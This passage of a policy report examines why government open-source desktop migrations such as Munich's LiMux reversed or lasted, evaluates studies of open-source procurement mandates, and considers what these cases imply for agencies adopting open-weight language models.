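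Reiter's *LiMux-Ausstieg durch die Hintertür?* (2017), the mayor's written answer to two Green councillors, put the whole IT overhaul at about €86 million over six years. Of this, €49 million was for the Windows desktop, and €37 million was for other work such as reorganising the IT departments and improving security. News reports often gave the price of the return to Windows as nearly €90 million, which is misleading because that is roughly the cost of the whole overhaul. Silicon UK gives €89 million for the overhaul and then lists "ancillary costs" of the switch for staff, consultants, internal services, hardware and licences. Those items add up to €86.1 million, so they must be the overhaul itself, not an addition to it. The remaining €3 million seems to be the testing and retraining that the same report mentions.

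However, €49 million is too low for a complete return to Microsoft products, because it includes Microsoft Office for only 6,000 users. The city would also have had to convert more than 12,000 forms and templates and over 300 macros (small programs inside documents) made for LibreOffice, so LiMux had created its own lock-in. The figure covers only cash spending and excludes the LiMux work that the city would discard, which Reiter had valued at about €14 million in 2014, according to *Windows 10 switchover will cost Linux champion Munich 50m*. *Why Munich should stick with Linux* reports that the Document Foundation, which is behind LibreOffice and had an obvious interest in a high number, expected a bill of about €90 million for Windows and Office together.

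*Analyse und wirtschaftliche Bewertung der Umstiegsszenarien von LibreOffice auf Microsoft Office* (2018), a report for the city by the accounting firm KPMG, examined whether Microsoft Office would be cheaper to run and found little difference. It recommended a gradual switch to Microsoft Office for other reasons, mainly standardisation and easier exchange of documents. The evidence behind this is weak. Only about half of the departments supplied the data that KPMG needed, the city brought the deadline forward by five weeks, and the public version omits the chapter on costs. The report also compared only two kinds of scenario, a continued mix of both office suites and a complete move to Microsoft. It did not consider a complete move to LibreOffice, which would also have standardised the city's office software.

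### Why Munich went back

Staff complained most often about trouble with documents. According to the City of Munich, Microsoft Office files often lost their formatting when staff opened them in LibreOffice, and in the worst cases became unusable. To deal with this, the city had offered Microsoft Office through central servers for more than three years, and by 2018 it had approved about 7,850 licences. The CSU councillor Kristina Frank spoke of "huge difficulties in communicating with other authorities" in The Register's *Munich council* (2017).

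Karl-Heinz Schneider, the city's IT chief, disagreed. He said in March 2017 that his staff had solved the compatibility problems and that there was no compelling technical reason to return. He had run the system and had a reputation to defend, but the planning paper partly supports him. It attributes some of the faults to the age of the city's LibreOffice version. A newer version corrected formatting errors, but the city could not install it quickly because too many other programs depended on the old one.

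Specialist programs are a stronger technical explanation. Councillors told The Register that about half of some 800 programs did not run on Linux. The city's paper confirms that suppliers of municipal software often offer only a Windows version. A supplier with hundreds of Windows customers has little reason to write a second version for Munich. Yet the consultants budgeted only 8,500 working days to adapt, package and test about 850 programs for Windows 10, or about ten days each. They assumed few programs would need real changes, because the move to Linux had already made most of them independent of the operating system where necessary. If they were right, the council voted to reverse the migration after the hardest part was over.

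The findings in Accenture's *Externe Untersuchung der IT der Landeshauptstadt München* (2016) were mostly about management, and the report's contents page lists organisation and processes first. The city's summary of the final review describes an IT service in poor condition. A central strategy unit, a central service provider and separate departmental IT teams shared responsibility. Two thirds of the programs were more than ten years old, some dating from the 1980s. The city managed user accounts in five different systems. A new program usually took three to five years from request to use, and a new desktop version could take two and a half years to reach everyone.

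These delays would have frustrated users of any operating system, but they hurt LiMux more because a city that maintains its own version of Linux must test and distribute every update itself. Munich was also still running Windows, so it needed tools and skills for both systems and had to pay for both.

In December 2013 Munich awarded a contract for open-source groupware, the shared system for e-mail and calendars. The city introduced the mail server in 2016, but the manufacturer could not deliver the remaining functions and repairs before the end of 2018, and the maker of Munich's existing calendar no longer supported it. As Reiter explained to the Green councillors, the project's steering group gave up in December 2016, and the city moved to Microsoft Exchange early the next year. The steering group made its decision two months before the council asked for a Windows plan, which is good evidence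 that Munich was moving away from open source for practical reasons too.

After surveys in 2013 and 2015, the city concluded that most employees were dissatisfied with its IT, and that perceived problems with LiMux and OpenOffice were a major reason. But according to the report on the cost of the switchover, only a minority had severe problems that they thought Windows and Microsoft Office would solve. The planning paper found that the Windows machines did not meet the departments' needs either, and warned that employees who expected Windows at work to resemble the version they used at home might be disappointed.

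None of this explains why the council chose Windows as the remedy. The consultants had recommended that Munich build a good Windows desktop and continue to improve LiMux, which they expected to remain in wide use for years. The SPD and CSU replaced this plan with a single Windows desktop for everyone. Softpedia (2017) reported that Schneider called the return to Windows a political decision.

The changes of coalition fit the dates of the policy changes better than the change of mayor, which many accounts blame for the reversal. Ude had championed LiMux and his successor, Reiter, was a critic of it, but both were Social Democrats. The SPD governed with the Greens until 2014 and then with the CSU. The preference for free software returned when the Greens rejoined the government in 2020, although Reiter was still mayor. Two changes of coalition are weak evidence, but they suggest that a policy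 like this depends on who holds the majority.

The most cynical explanation for Munich's return to Windows is that it was a favour to Microsoft, which moved its German headquarters from a suburb into the city in 2016. Reiter denied any connection. Microsoft announced the move in 2013, while Ude was still mayor, so a simple exchange of favours is unlikely. Having Microsoft as a large local employer may still have made councillors friendlier towards its products. Critics also pointed out that Accenture is a Microsoft partner, but this is less troubling because Accenture did not tell the city to abandon LiMux.

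People seem to have been dissatisfied because of poor management and a few real technical obstacles, and the city responded by dropping Linux because it had a new majority. LiMux might have survived under that majority if the IT department had been better run, because people would have had less to complain about. Cost was not the main reason. The consultants did not estimate a financial return on the overhaul, and the city did not quantify its benefits.

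### Vienna, the Foreign Office and Freiburg

Vienna released its own Linux desktop, Wienux, in 2005. A study for the city had found that 7,500 of about 16,000 workstations could use OpenOffice and that 4,800 of those could also run Linux. Unlike Munich, Vienna left the choice to its departments. By 2008 only about 1,000 machines ran Wienux, some 720 of them in kindergartens.

The kindergartens needed a program for testing children's language skills that worked only with Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser. The city therefore moved those machines to Windows, which removed most of Wienux's users at once, and ended the migration in 2009. The official technical reason was plausible, but one incompatible program could have such a large effect only because so few departments had volunteered. Munich, with thousands of Linux users, could have handled such a program with a few Windows machines or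 a central server.

The German Foreign Office began moving its servers to open source in 2001 and later extended the migration to desktops, including those in embassies. It planned to convert all of its roughly 11,000 desktops. The migration was a model case for a while. A diplomat who had managed the ministry's IT said in the late 2000s that a desktop there cost about €1,000 a year to run, compared with an average of more than €3,000 in other ministries.

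In 2010 the ministry decided to return to Windows. The federal government defended the decision in early 2011 in reply to a question from members of parliament, saying that users had complained about missing functions and poor compatibility with other systems. It also said that training staff and adapting the software, for instance by writing printer and scanner drivers, had cost more than expected.

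The second reason is hard to reconcile with the earlier figure of €1,000. That figure may have left out development work, or costs may have risen as the ministry moved from servers and simple desktops to more demanding users. A new minister from a different party also took over in October 2009. The timing is consistent with a political explanation, but it is the only evidence for one.

In 2007 the city council of Freiburg, in south-west Germany, decided to replace Microsoft Office with OpenOffice on about 2,000 workstations and to use an open document format, while keeping Windows. The switch was never complete, and many employees continued to use Microsoft Office 2000 alongside OpenOffice. In November 2012 the council voted to buy Microsoft Office 2010.

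An outside consultant had told the council that OpenOffice was slow, caused problems with documents from other authorities and had not brought the expected savings. The consultant also saw a risk in OpenOffice's developers having split into two rival projects. Open-source organisations objected that Freiburg had tested an outdated version and had judged the whole idea by a half-finished migration. They had a point about the version, but a city that needs the newest release for acceptable results must be able to install it promptly, and neither Freiburg nor Munich could.

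### What the cases can and cannot show

All four bodies ran Microsoft's products beside the open-source ones for years, and staff who exchanged documents between the two noticed the faults. These cases can't establish that half-finished migrations fail, because migrations that lasted may have gone through the same stage.

Writers also chose these cases for their fame. Munich attracted attention because it was a large city that had turned down Microsoft's chief executive, and its reversal made a better story than an office that kept its open-source software. Four reversals are not enough to estimate how often migrations fail. They all took place in Germany and Austria and mostly involved office computers, which receive outside documents every day.

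Officials' stated reasons may not be their real ones. Munich's planning paper of November 2017 fulfilled a request that the council had made in February, so city officials had good reason to collect arguments for Windows. A ministry that wants to change supplier will rarely cite a change of minister if it can cite a technical problem, such as printer drivers. Statements that go against the speaker's interest are more useful evidence, such as the city's admission that its Windows machines were also inadequate. Munich also kept most of its cost calculation in a confidential annex, which makes its reasons harder to judge.

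The table lists the cause of each reversal and rates the evidence for it. "Strong" means documents or dates support the cause independently of what the decision-makers said. "Moderate" means the official reason is plausible but has little independent support, and "weak" means the evidence is mainly timing or suspicion.

| Case | Technical | Organisational | Financial | Political |
|---|---|---|---|---|
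| Munich, LiMux (go-ahead 2004, reversed 2017) | Moderate: document exchange and Windows-only programs | Strong: fragmented IT, slow updates, two systems | Weak: no published saving from the return | Strong: the council went beyond the consultants' advice |
| Vienna, Wienux (released 2005, stopped 2009) | Strong: the language test needed Internet Explorer | Moderate: voluntary adoption left few users | Weak | Weak |
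| German Foreign Office (begun 2001, reversed 2010) | Moderate: compatibility, printer and scanner drivers | Weak | Moderate: adaptation and training cost more than expected | Weak: new minister in 2009 |
| Freiburg, OpenOffice (begun 2007, reversed 2012) | Moderate: slow software and document exchange | Strong: outdated version, two office suites | Moderate: expected savings did not appear | Weak |

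## Case reports of government migrations that lasted

The clearest case of a large migration that lasted is the French National Gendarmerie, a military force that polices the countryside and small towns. It replaced Microsoft Office with open-source software in 2005 and now runs Linux on nearly all its computers. Schleswig-Holstein, Germany's northernmost state, has replaced most of its Microsoft office and mail software since 2024, but that migration is too recent to count as lasting. Munich's council voted to drop LiMux, the city's Linux-based desktop system, only four years after the city had declared the migration complete.

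### The French Gendarmerie

The Gendarmerie started with programs that also run on Windows. It replaced its first 20,000 copies of Microsoft Office with OpenOffice in 2004, converted the rest of its 90,000 office suites in 2005, and made the open document format its national standard. In 2006 it began introducing the Firefox browser and the Thunderbird mail program on 70,000 workstations.

The French Gendarmerie turned to replacing its operating system in 2008. Microsoft was phasing out Windows XP, and staff would have needed retraining for the next version of Windows anyway. The force created GendBuntu, its own version of Ubuntu, and put it on 5,000 machines, one on each police station's network, mainly for training. It ordered 20,000 computers without an operating system in 2010 and began the large-scale installation in January 2011. GendBuntu ran on 43,000 computers in December 2013 and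 on 65,000 of 77,000 six months later, after Microsoft had ended support for XP. By June 2024 it ran on 103,164, or 97 percent of workstations.

The force expected to save about €2 million a year on software, or about €26 for each of its 77,000 computers. In 2013 it reported that the total cost of owning its computers had fallen by 40 percent. Even if these self-reported figures are right, €2 million is very little for a force with a budget of several billion euros, so the savings probably don't explain why the migration lasted.

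The order of the steps probably helped. Changing the browser in 2006 would have exposed any program that worked only with Internet Explorer, years before the Gendarmerie moved its desktops to Linux. Vienna discovered such a program after it had installed Wienux. Gendarmes who moved to GendBuntu also kept the office, browser and mail programs they already knew. Once the force had bought thousands of computers without Windows, returning to Windows would have meant buying new licences. No elected council votes on a police force's desktops, and the migration has continued through three changes of president.

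### Schleswig-Holstein

Schleswig-Holstein's parliament voted unanimously in June 2018 to give open source a special role, according to *Digitalisierung in Schleswig-Holstein* (2018), a press release from the state's data protection commissioner. In April 2024 the cabinet made LibreOffice the standard for about 30,000 employees. It also announced replacements for Windows, the mail and collaboration software, the directory service that manages user accounts, and the telephone system, according to The Drop Times' *Schleswig-Holstein Advances Open-Source Migration Across State IT*.

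The migration is furthest along in office software and email. Schleswig-Holstein has removed Microsoft Office from almost 80 percent of workstations outside the tax administration, which has its own timetable. The rest still need it for specialist applications. heise online's *Schleswig-Holstein's e-mail systems converted to open source* reports that the mail migration covered more than 40,000 mailboxes and ended in early October 2025 after six months. The move to Linux has barely begun. The State Chancellery, the head office of the state government, started replacing its Windows computers in August 2026, as digital minister Dirk Schrödter (2026) announced. By September, more than 200 people there used Linux, less than 1 percent of the state's employees, according to a Heise report reposted in s3n🧩net's *Lesezeichen · Nachfolger von Windows*. The telephone system may take until 2029.

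Mail caused the most trouble. The original timetable in a presentation by Schrödter (2024) allowed a year from September 2024. The migration started in April 2025 and finished almost on schedule, so the state did the work in half the planned time. It also copied every mailbox in full so employees would not have to sort old entries. By September the new system held more than nine million calendar entries, many with attached files, and its database could not handle the load. Schrödter explained this to parliament in the Staatskanzlei Schleswig-Holstein's *Migration der Landesverwaltung auf Open-Xchange* (2025). Open-Xchange, the software's maker, and Dataport, a public IT provider that serves several states, had agreed on a design based on similar migrations elsewhere. They had to change it over several evenings while employees put up with long delays.

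heise online's *Open source migration* reports that judges complained they sometimes could not reach their e-mail, including urgent requests for arrests and searches, and that the police union spoke of "chaos". Schrödter had told employees that nobody learns to ride a bicycle by watching, but later apologised to them. Wölbert's *Comment on the switch to open source* strongly supports the project, but also lists a serious data protection mishap, overtime and poor involvement of the unions. The poor union involvement is awkward for the state because Jan Philipp Albrecht, a former minister there, had blamed Munich's failure on too little involvement of employees, as quoted in *Open source FTW*.

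Some complaints concern missing functions. When the state removed Microsoft Office 2016, employees also lost the note-taking program OneNote, and its replacement could do less. The government told parliament that it had never intended to copy every Microsoft function. It approved 55 OneNote licences until the end of 2026, all for the interior ministry and the police, and required applicants to have a plan to do without them by then (Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag, *Ersatz von Microsoft OneNote durch die Nextcloud-Anwendung „Kollektive“*, 2025). In Munich, by contrast, the exceptions grew for years.

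The ministry expected to save more than €15 million in licence costs in 2026, against one-off costs of €9 million, according to heise online's *Goodbye, Microsoft*. Slides by Schrödter date the €15 million to 2025. These figures leave out employees' time. The net saving for 2026 is €6 million, or about €200 per employee, and most of that would be lost if each employee lost half a day of work. DigitalHub.SH, a regional innovation network, counted more than 16,000 hours of work by change managers in the first eight months of 2025. But the lost time should shrink as people get used to the software, while the licence savings recur every year, so the project will probably save money if it continues.

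Employees are still divided over the switch. In October 2026, n-tv's *49 Prozent sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv* (2026) reported that 49 percent of them rated it positively. This is a decent result a year after the mail problems, but a new government that wanted to reverse the switch could cite plenty of dissatisfied employees.

### France's 2026 plan and other announcements

In April 2026 the French government announced that DINUM, the directorate that coordinates the state's digital policy, would leave Windows for Linux. The government also told each ministry to write a plan by autumn for reducing its dependence on suppliers outside Europe, according to DINUM's *Souveraineté numérique* (2026). The plans had to cover desktops, AI, databases and several other fields, but a ministry could comply with a plan that keeps Windows for years.

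The director of DINUM, Stéphanie Schaer, told a parliamentary inquiry under oath that all 250 of its employees would have Linux desktops by the end of the year. The Gendarmerie already has about 400 times as many Linux desktops. Schaer also said that ministries do their own buying, though DINUM must approve their largest projects. The record of the hearing, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 25* (2026), describes more progress with messaging. Tchap, the state's open-source messaging service, has more than 400,000 regular users, but it also runs on Windows, so its success is little evidence of whether ministries will switch their desktops to Linux.

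Other governments have announced migrations. Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, which borders Schleswig-Holstein, plans to give more than 50,000 employees open-source systems, according to taz's *Digitale Unabhängigkeit* (2026). Denmark's digital ministry announced a switch to LibreOffice in 2025, according to It's FOSS's *Hurray! This German State Decides to Save €15 Million Each Year*. Such announcements are weak evidence of lasting demand. The German parliament's technology assessment office (TAB) notes in *Open source software in public administration* that even ambitious state and municipal strategies have not yet led to widespread use.

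### Which conditions explain the difference

The table compares the two migrations above with the four reversals on five conditions that might explain why some last.

| Case | Gradual order | Central command | Open file format | In-house skills | Lasting political backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gendarmerie (lasted) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Schleswig-Holstein (under way) | Yes | Yes, outside the tax offices | Yes | Partly, with help from Dataport and suppliers | So far |
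| Munich (reversed) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Until 2014 |
| German Foreign Office (reversed) | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Freiburg (reversed) | Office suite only | Weak | Yes | Weak | Until 2012 |
| Vienna (reversed) | No, departments chose | No | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |

Munich also replaced its office suite before its operating system, so that order alone does not make a migration last. The Gendarmerie finished each step faster. It used two office suites side by side for about a year, while Freiburg did so for five years and Munich never stopped. Adopting an open file format is not enough either, since Freiburg did so and still went back. Open formats make it easier to change programs later, but they don't help much when other authorities keep sending Word files.

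Among in-house skills, the ability to update a system on time seems to matter more than the ability to build one. Munich built its own version of Linux in-house, but then took up to two and a half years to get a new version to everyone. The Gendarmerie also maintains its own version, but since 2010 it has adopted each of Ubuntu's long-term releases, which come out every two years. Schleswig-Holstein instead has commercial suppliers develop the software and Dataport run it.

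Central command is the explanation that best fits why some migrations lasted. A headquarters or cabinet can set a date for removing the old software, which Vienna never did. The one exception is the German Foreign Office, which returned to Windows even though it is a single ministry. One possible reason is that diplomats constantly exchange documents with other ministries and governments, while much of a police force's paperwork stays inside the force.

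Political backing also fits the pattern, but the Gendarmerie's case suggests that politicians may only need to leave a migration alone. Schleswig-Holstein's project has had broad support since 2018, and the opposition mostly criticises its management, not its aim. The next state election, due in 2027, will be a better test. In *Der Weg zu einer souveränen Bildungs-IT aus Ländersicht*, Schrödter (2026) gives conditions for a similar change in schools, including responsible leadership, products already proven by others, binding milestones and central provision. These are sensible, but he is defending his own project. One lasting case and four reversals can't show which condition is decisive.

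### What carries over to language models

A language model should be much easier to replace than a desktop system. Many programs for running open-weight models accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's service. If an agency has built its tools around that format, a developer can switch models by changing an address, a model name and an access key. Officials still see the same text box, so they need little retraining, and there are no old documents to convert.

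Specialist programs could still cause lock-in, as they did in Munich. A tool may depend on features that only one supplier offers, such as its file storage or its method for letting a model operate other software. An assistant built into a closed office suite is worse, because the supplier decides which models it can use. An agency that has already replaced its office and mail programs has more freedom to choose models. Schrödter said in an interview in Capgemini's *Open source* that Schleswig-Holstein is preparing to add an AI assistant to its open-source mail system.

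Hosting is a new cost for an agency that previously bought a closed service. The agency has to buy or rent specialised chips, keep the system secure and provide enough capacity for busy hours. The mail problems in Schleswig-Holstein show that even an experienced supplier and operator can misjudge the load. Slow IT departments would also do more damage than they did with desktops, because a language model that is two and a half years old is several generations behind, while an office program of that age can still be used to write letters.

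The quality gap between closed and open-weight models may be the largest obstacle. Munich's staff could see the formatting problems they complained about, but a weaker model may misread a file without anyone noticing. Employees who use a better model at home will still notice that the one at work is worse, and some may paste official documents into the better one, which defeats the purpose of running a model locally.

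Schleswig-Holstein's administration has used proprietary AI models on international platforms since 2023, but it has begun to change its supplier. In the same interview, Schrödter described a pilot that gives 1,000 employees LLMoin, an assistant hosted on European infrastructure. He did not say whether LLMoin uses an open-weight model, and European hosting alone does not mean that it does.

### Replacing the model in a document-search tool

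Suppose a ministry has a tool that answers officials' questions from two million internal documents. The tool first splits the documents into passages. An embedding model, which is separate from the large language model that writes the answers and usually smaller, turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When an official asks a question, the tool converts it to numbers in the same way, finds the closest passages and sends them to the large language model with instructions to answer from them and cite them.

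The ministry now wants to replace the closed language model with an open-weight one on its own machines. It can keep the documents, the access rights and the screen that officials use. The following work remains:

1. **Connection.** If the tool uses a standard interface, this takes hours. If it relies on the old supplier's file search or other special features, developers have to rebuild that part.
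2. **Hosting.** With 10,000 officials asking ten questions a day, and a fifth of the questions in the busiest hour, the system must answer almost six questions a second. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 100 gigabytes of chip memory at one byte per weight, before any room for the text it processes.
3. **Search index.** The ministry can keep the index if it keeps the embedding model. If that also belongs to the old supplier, the ministry must convert every passage again, because numbers from different embedding models are not comparable. At ten passages per document and 1,000 passages a second, this takes less than six hours of computing.
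4. **Instructions.** Developers wrote these by trial and error for the old model. The new one may cite passages differently, or answer from memory when it should say that the documents contain no answer.
5. **Evaluation.** Officials need to write test questions with known answers. At 20 minutes each, 300 questions take 100 hours. If the new model gets 90 percent right, the margin of error is still about three percentage points either way, so a small loss of quality could escape the test.
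6. **Safeguards and approval.** The old supplier's filters and abuse monitoring disappear, so the ministry has to provide its own. It also needs new security and data protection reviews.
7. **Maintenance.** Someone has to update the software and repeat much of this work for each new model.

A ministry that already has the machines and skills can do most of this in weeks or a few months. Without them, hosting could take longer than everything else combined. The evaluation is worth keeping because the ministry can use the same questions to test every later model, open or closed.

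This ease of replacement weakens one argument for open weights. Schaer told the French inquiry that sovereignty includes the state's ability to replace any component of its systems. A ministry that uses a closed model still has much of that ability if it has a standard interface, a good set of tests and another available supplier. Schrödter would not consider this enough. He argued in the interview that "a European proprietary dependency is still a dependency".

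Governments can also abandon open-weight models more easily than open-source desktop software. Munich needed years and about €49 million to bring back Windows, and the Gendarmerie would have to buy licences for about 100,000 computers to do the same. A ministry that has kept its old connection to a closed model could switch back in a day. If a better closed model appears, or a new minister prefers one, the cost of switching will do little to prevent the change.

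## Surveys and statistical studies of open-source policies

Six migrations are too few to show how often a mandate changes what agencies buy. Surveys cover many more governments, but they mostly count policies. Economists have estimated how software development and start-ups changed after governments favoured open source, but they didn't measure what those governments bought. The effect of mandates on purchases therefore remains largely unmeasured, even for ordinary software.

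### The 16-country study

*Software Reuse through Open Source Software in the Public Sector* (Linåker and Muto, 2024), commissioned by Denmark's digital agency and its association of municipalities, is the broadest recent comparison of policy and practice. It covers 16 countries, although the text usually gives the number as 15. Linåker and Muto chose most of them for their high rankings in international indexes of digital government, and added France for its long use of open source and New Zealand for geographical balance. For each country, they read laws, strategies and guidelines, wrote a case report, and checked it with one or two knowledgeable people, usually officials. They left out suppliers and civil society.

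Surveying officials is a good way to find out what policies exist, but it is less reliable for judging their effects, because officials may be reluctant to call their own government's policy a failure. The countries surveyed are also unusually advanced, so the results may make governments in general look more successful than they are.

The purchasing policies varied in strength. Colombia, Finland and Luxembourg had little more than general endorsements in government programmes. Denmark and Iceland advised agencies to consider open source on an equal footing with closed products. The United Kingdom had a comply-or-explain rule for central government agencies, which the rest of the public sector could treat as good practice.

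Many of the stricter rules, like the Dutch one, applied to publishing software rather than buying it. Estonia had a similar publication law but no general purchasing policy. The French and Dutch purchasing policies were only advisory. Japan and South Korea aimed their policies mainly at domestic technology companies.

Linåker and Muto warn that policies "do not always reflect the actual practice". Muto went further in July 2026, in a contribution to a report by OpenUK, a British industry body. She wrote that the gap between having a policy and changing what public bodies acquire had proved very wide, and that agencies use the "unless" in "open, unless" more often than not. Muto chairs OpenForum Europe, a think tank that promotes open source, so she has a reason to want stricter rules, but she is also conceding that policies of the kind her organisation favours have disappointed. Her judgement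 is probably right, but she gives no count and the 16-country study did not sample tenders, so agencies might use the exception in 55 percent of cases or in 95 percent.

### How agencies use the exceptions

Under a comply-or-explain rule, the office that wants a closed product often writes the explanation for not choosing an open one. It can require compatibility with a closed system it already owns and then truthfully record that no open product meets its needs, so exceptions can become routine without anyone lying.

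Purchasing offices also have few incentives to try something new. Singh and Warso argue in *Public procurement as a strategic lever for digital sovereignty* (2026) that many European buyers still decide mainly on price, because they lack expertise and fear that other criteria will invite legal challenges. Many also lack the staff to check whether a supplier keeps its promises after winning a contract. The Digital Public Goods Alliance (2026) interviewed digital leaders from eleven countries and organisations and found that the unwritten rules of procurement offices matter more than formal policy.

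Italy's Article 68 shows how a strong comply-or-explain rule can fail. *Government Technology Policy, Social Value, and National Competitiveness* (Nagle, 2019) reports that nine months after a 2012 version of the rule became law, the working group assigned to explain how agencies should compare open and proprietary software had still issued no guidance. In early 2016, the agency that had pushed for the rule was ignoring it. The law included no monitoring or penalties. Nagle relies on two accounts from the time, not on a sample of Italian purchases, but without a method for comparing software, even a willing agency would have found it difficult to comply properly.

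In Ecuador, a public body that can't obtain the preferred kind of open-source software must justify the alternative to the national e-government authority, which considers sustainability, security and cost, according to *Prioritize open source procurement*, a guide to such rules. This is better than letting the body approve its own exceptions, because the authority doesn't have to use the software. The value of the review still depends on how often the authority refuses, since approving every request would only add paperwork.

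### OpenForum Europe's reviews

OpenForum Europe's *Progress and trends in the national open source policies and legal frameworks* (October 2026) draws on recent policy documents and eight updated reports on EU countries. It finds growing interest in digital sovereignty, more national strategies and agencies for open source, and more joint European and international bodies. Switzerland and Ukraine, which it examines separately, justify open source in similar terms.

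The previous edition, *Progress and trends in the national open source policies and legal frameworks* (Daxhelet and Karhu, 2026), had a larger sample and gave more numbers. It scored features of 23 European countries' policies as present, partly present or absent. Twenty countries had at least one open-source policy. Six countries (Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Hungary, Malta, Serbia and Slovenia) had stopped adopting policies or let old ones lapse without replacement. The causes included changes of government, tight budgets and lack of technical knowledge.

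Only a quarter of the countries with a policy connected it to digital sovereignty. The stronger emphasis on sovereignty in October may reflect a real change during 2026, but the two editions cover different sets of countries, so they don't establish a trend.

Daxhelet and Karhu report "increased adoption" in 70 percent of countries, but they mean the adoption of policies and do not count tenders or contracts. Linåker and Muto (2025) call the measurement of governments' open-source use limited in *Advancing Digital Government through Open Source Indicators*, a later paper from the 16-country study. The OECD's index of digital government, for example, includes a question on whether guidelines on open source are available, and a government could score well on it without buying any open-source software. None of these surveys reports how often agencies specified open source, bought it, or used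 an exception, all of which a tender audit would have to record.

### Nagle's estimate for France

In September 2012 the French prime minister, Jean-Marc Ayrault, signed Circular 5608, which told central government departments to consider open source when they bought software or substantially revised it. Frank Nagle, then an economist at Harvard Business School, used the circular to study what happens when a government suddenly favours open source.

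Nagle counted commits, which are saved changes to code, in public projects on GitHub, the largest site for open-source development. The data ran from January 2009 to September 2016. The comparison group consisted of 20 other countries that belonged to both the EU and the OECD. Italy was left out of the group because it had passed a similar law a month earlier. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in France:

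effect = (France after − France before) − (others after − others before)

Assuming French commits would otherwise have grown as they did elsewhere, Nagle estimated that the circular added 50,000 to 57,000 commits a month, or about 600,000 a year, and 67 to 245 new contributors a month. Paying programmers to write the extra code would have cost about $20 million a year.

One problem is that the method compares numbers of commits, not percentage growth, even though GitHub was growing quickly everywhere. Suppose commits rose fivefold in every country, from 20,000 to 100,000 a month in France and from 5,000 to 25,000 in the average comparison country. The circular's estimated effect would be 60,000 extra commits a month even if it had done nothing. Nagle adjusted for population, income and other differences, but these adjustments may not remove the problem.

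A second comparison deals with this better. Nagle built a "synthetic France", a weighted mix of other countries whose commits closely matched French ones before the circular (20,659 a month against 20,656). After the circular, France was ahead of the mix in most months. This is reasonable evidence that French contributions grew unusually fast, but causes other than the circular remain possible. For instance, in 2013 the free programming school École 42 opened in Paris and the government launched its French Tech campaign for start-ups.

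Nagle also ran the main test on Italy, where officials had largely ignored the law, and found no significant rise in commits. This is evidence against the idea that the trend that leads to such laws also increases commits. It is weaker evidence against bias from differences in size, because Italy contributed less code than France and the same bias would have been smaller there.

More seriously, Nagle did not measure government purchases. The study treats the circular as a requirement that sharply raised demand, but Linåker and Muto classify it as advisory, and the country's open-source trade body has complained that the state kept buying closed products under a later French law. The circular may still have encouraged contributions directly, since it recommended that departments spend 5 to 10 percent of any savings on the open-source projects they used. But if departments barely changed what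 they bought, most of the rise probably had another cause.

The estimates for the wider economy are weaker. Nagle calculated that the circular brought in at least 883 new contributors a year and that every 21 to 38 new contributors led to one additional IT start-up, or 23 to 42 start-ups a year, compared with 229 founded in France in 2012. The same reasoning gives 48 to 102 new IT jobs for each new contributor, or 42,000 to 90,000 jobs a year in a country that had 642,000. Nagle points out that GitHub misses many contributors, but a simpler explanation for such high ratios is that contributors, start-ups and jobs all increase when a technology industry grows. The direct comparison of companies' use of open source found no significant effect of the circular.

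### Open source and economic output

The European Commission paid for a much larger study, *The impact of Open Source Software and Hardware* (2021), by Blind, Böhm and colleagues. They compared countries' GitHub contributions with their output, productivity, start-ups and employment over time. According to the Commission's *Commission publishes study on the impact of Open Source* (2021), they estimated that EU companies invested about €1 billion in open-source software in 2018 and that the European economy gained €65 billion to €95 billion. They also predicted that a 10 percent increase in contributions would add 0.4 to 0.6 percent to GDP each year and produce more than 600 additional technology start-ups.

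The estimated gain appears to be the GDP prediction expressed in euros, so these headline figures may not be independent. The EU, which then included the United Kingdom, had a GDP of about €16 trillion in 2018, and 0.4 to 0.6 percent of that is €64 billion to €96 billion. The abstract of *The impact of open source software and hardware* also gives a cost-benefit ratio of "above 1:4", which is far more conservative than the 1:65 found by dividing the headline gain by the investment.

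Cause and effect are hard to separate in such data, because a richer country can employ more programmers, who then contribute more code. Commits are also a crude measure, since a trivial correction counts as much as an important new function. According to its *Open Source Impact Study*, OpenForum Europe carried out the study with the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI. Muto was a co-author. Much of the evidence in this field comes from a small group of people who favour open source, though that doesn't make the estimates wrong.

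*Estimating the GDP effect of Open Source Software* (Blind and Schubert, 2023) found that countries gain when the world's stock of open-source code grows, but that smaller countries' own contributions reduce their output because competitors abroad use the code for free. The net effect was still positive, and the paper estimated that the average country's GDP would be 2.2 percent lower in the long run if no one worldwide contributed. A government acting alone may therefore do better by using other countries' code than by paying for its own.

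### What transfers to AI models

The evidence on exceptions probably applies well to AI models, because the same offices will buy them. Those offices may find exceptions even easier to justify for models, since a closed model will often score higher than the open ones on some test.

The evidence on open-source contributions applies poorly to AI models. Code grows through many small additions, and the typical commit in Nagle's data changes a single line. A thousand people can improve a program over several years, and it may be useful from the start. A frontier model needs one very large training run, with the money and chips available at the same time, so volunteers can't build it through small contributions. Nagle values four years of extra French commits at about $80 million. Even if the circular caused all of them, that is less than the hundreds of millions it costs to develop a leading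 model.

A mandate could still increase small contributions related to a model, such as programs for running it, test questions in a national language, or versions fine-tuned for particular jobs. Open-source AI activity on GitHub would then rise sharply, even if no additional frontier model were released. Nagle's result is some evidence that public demand can stimulate open development, but almost no evidence about whether a developer will publish its best weights.

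### Data that would measure a mandate's effect

To measure the effect on model purchases, governments would need to record, for each AI system:

- the model and version, its licence, and who runs it;
- what the agency paid for access, hosting and support, and how much of this reached the model's developer;
- whether an open-weight model was among the bids, and any exception the agency used;
- how many requests the model handled, because an agency can download a model without signing a contract.

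Researchers would also need a comparison group. In Germany, they could use the states, since the federal open-source priority binds federal authorities but not the states. If the open-weight share of new AI contracts rose from 20 to 45 percent in federal agencies and from 20 to 40 percent in the states over the same period, the rule would account for about 5 points of the 25-point federal rise. With 200 contracts in each group before and after, the margin of error would be about 12 points, so researchers would need well over a thousand per group to detect an effect that small.

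The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would be harder to evaluate because it would apply to every member state at once, but the one-year delay before it applies would give governments time to record what they buy without it. Measuring its effect on releases would also require knowing which developers received public money and whether they published models that they would otherwise have kept closed.

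## Economic theory: who would pay for open frontier models

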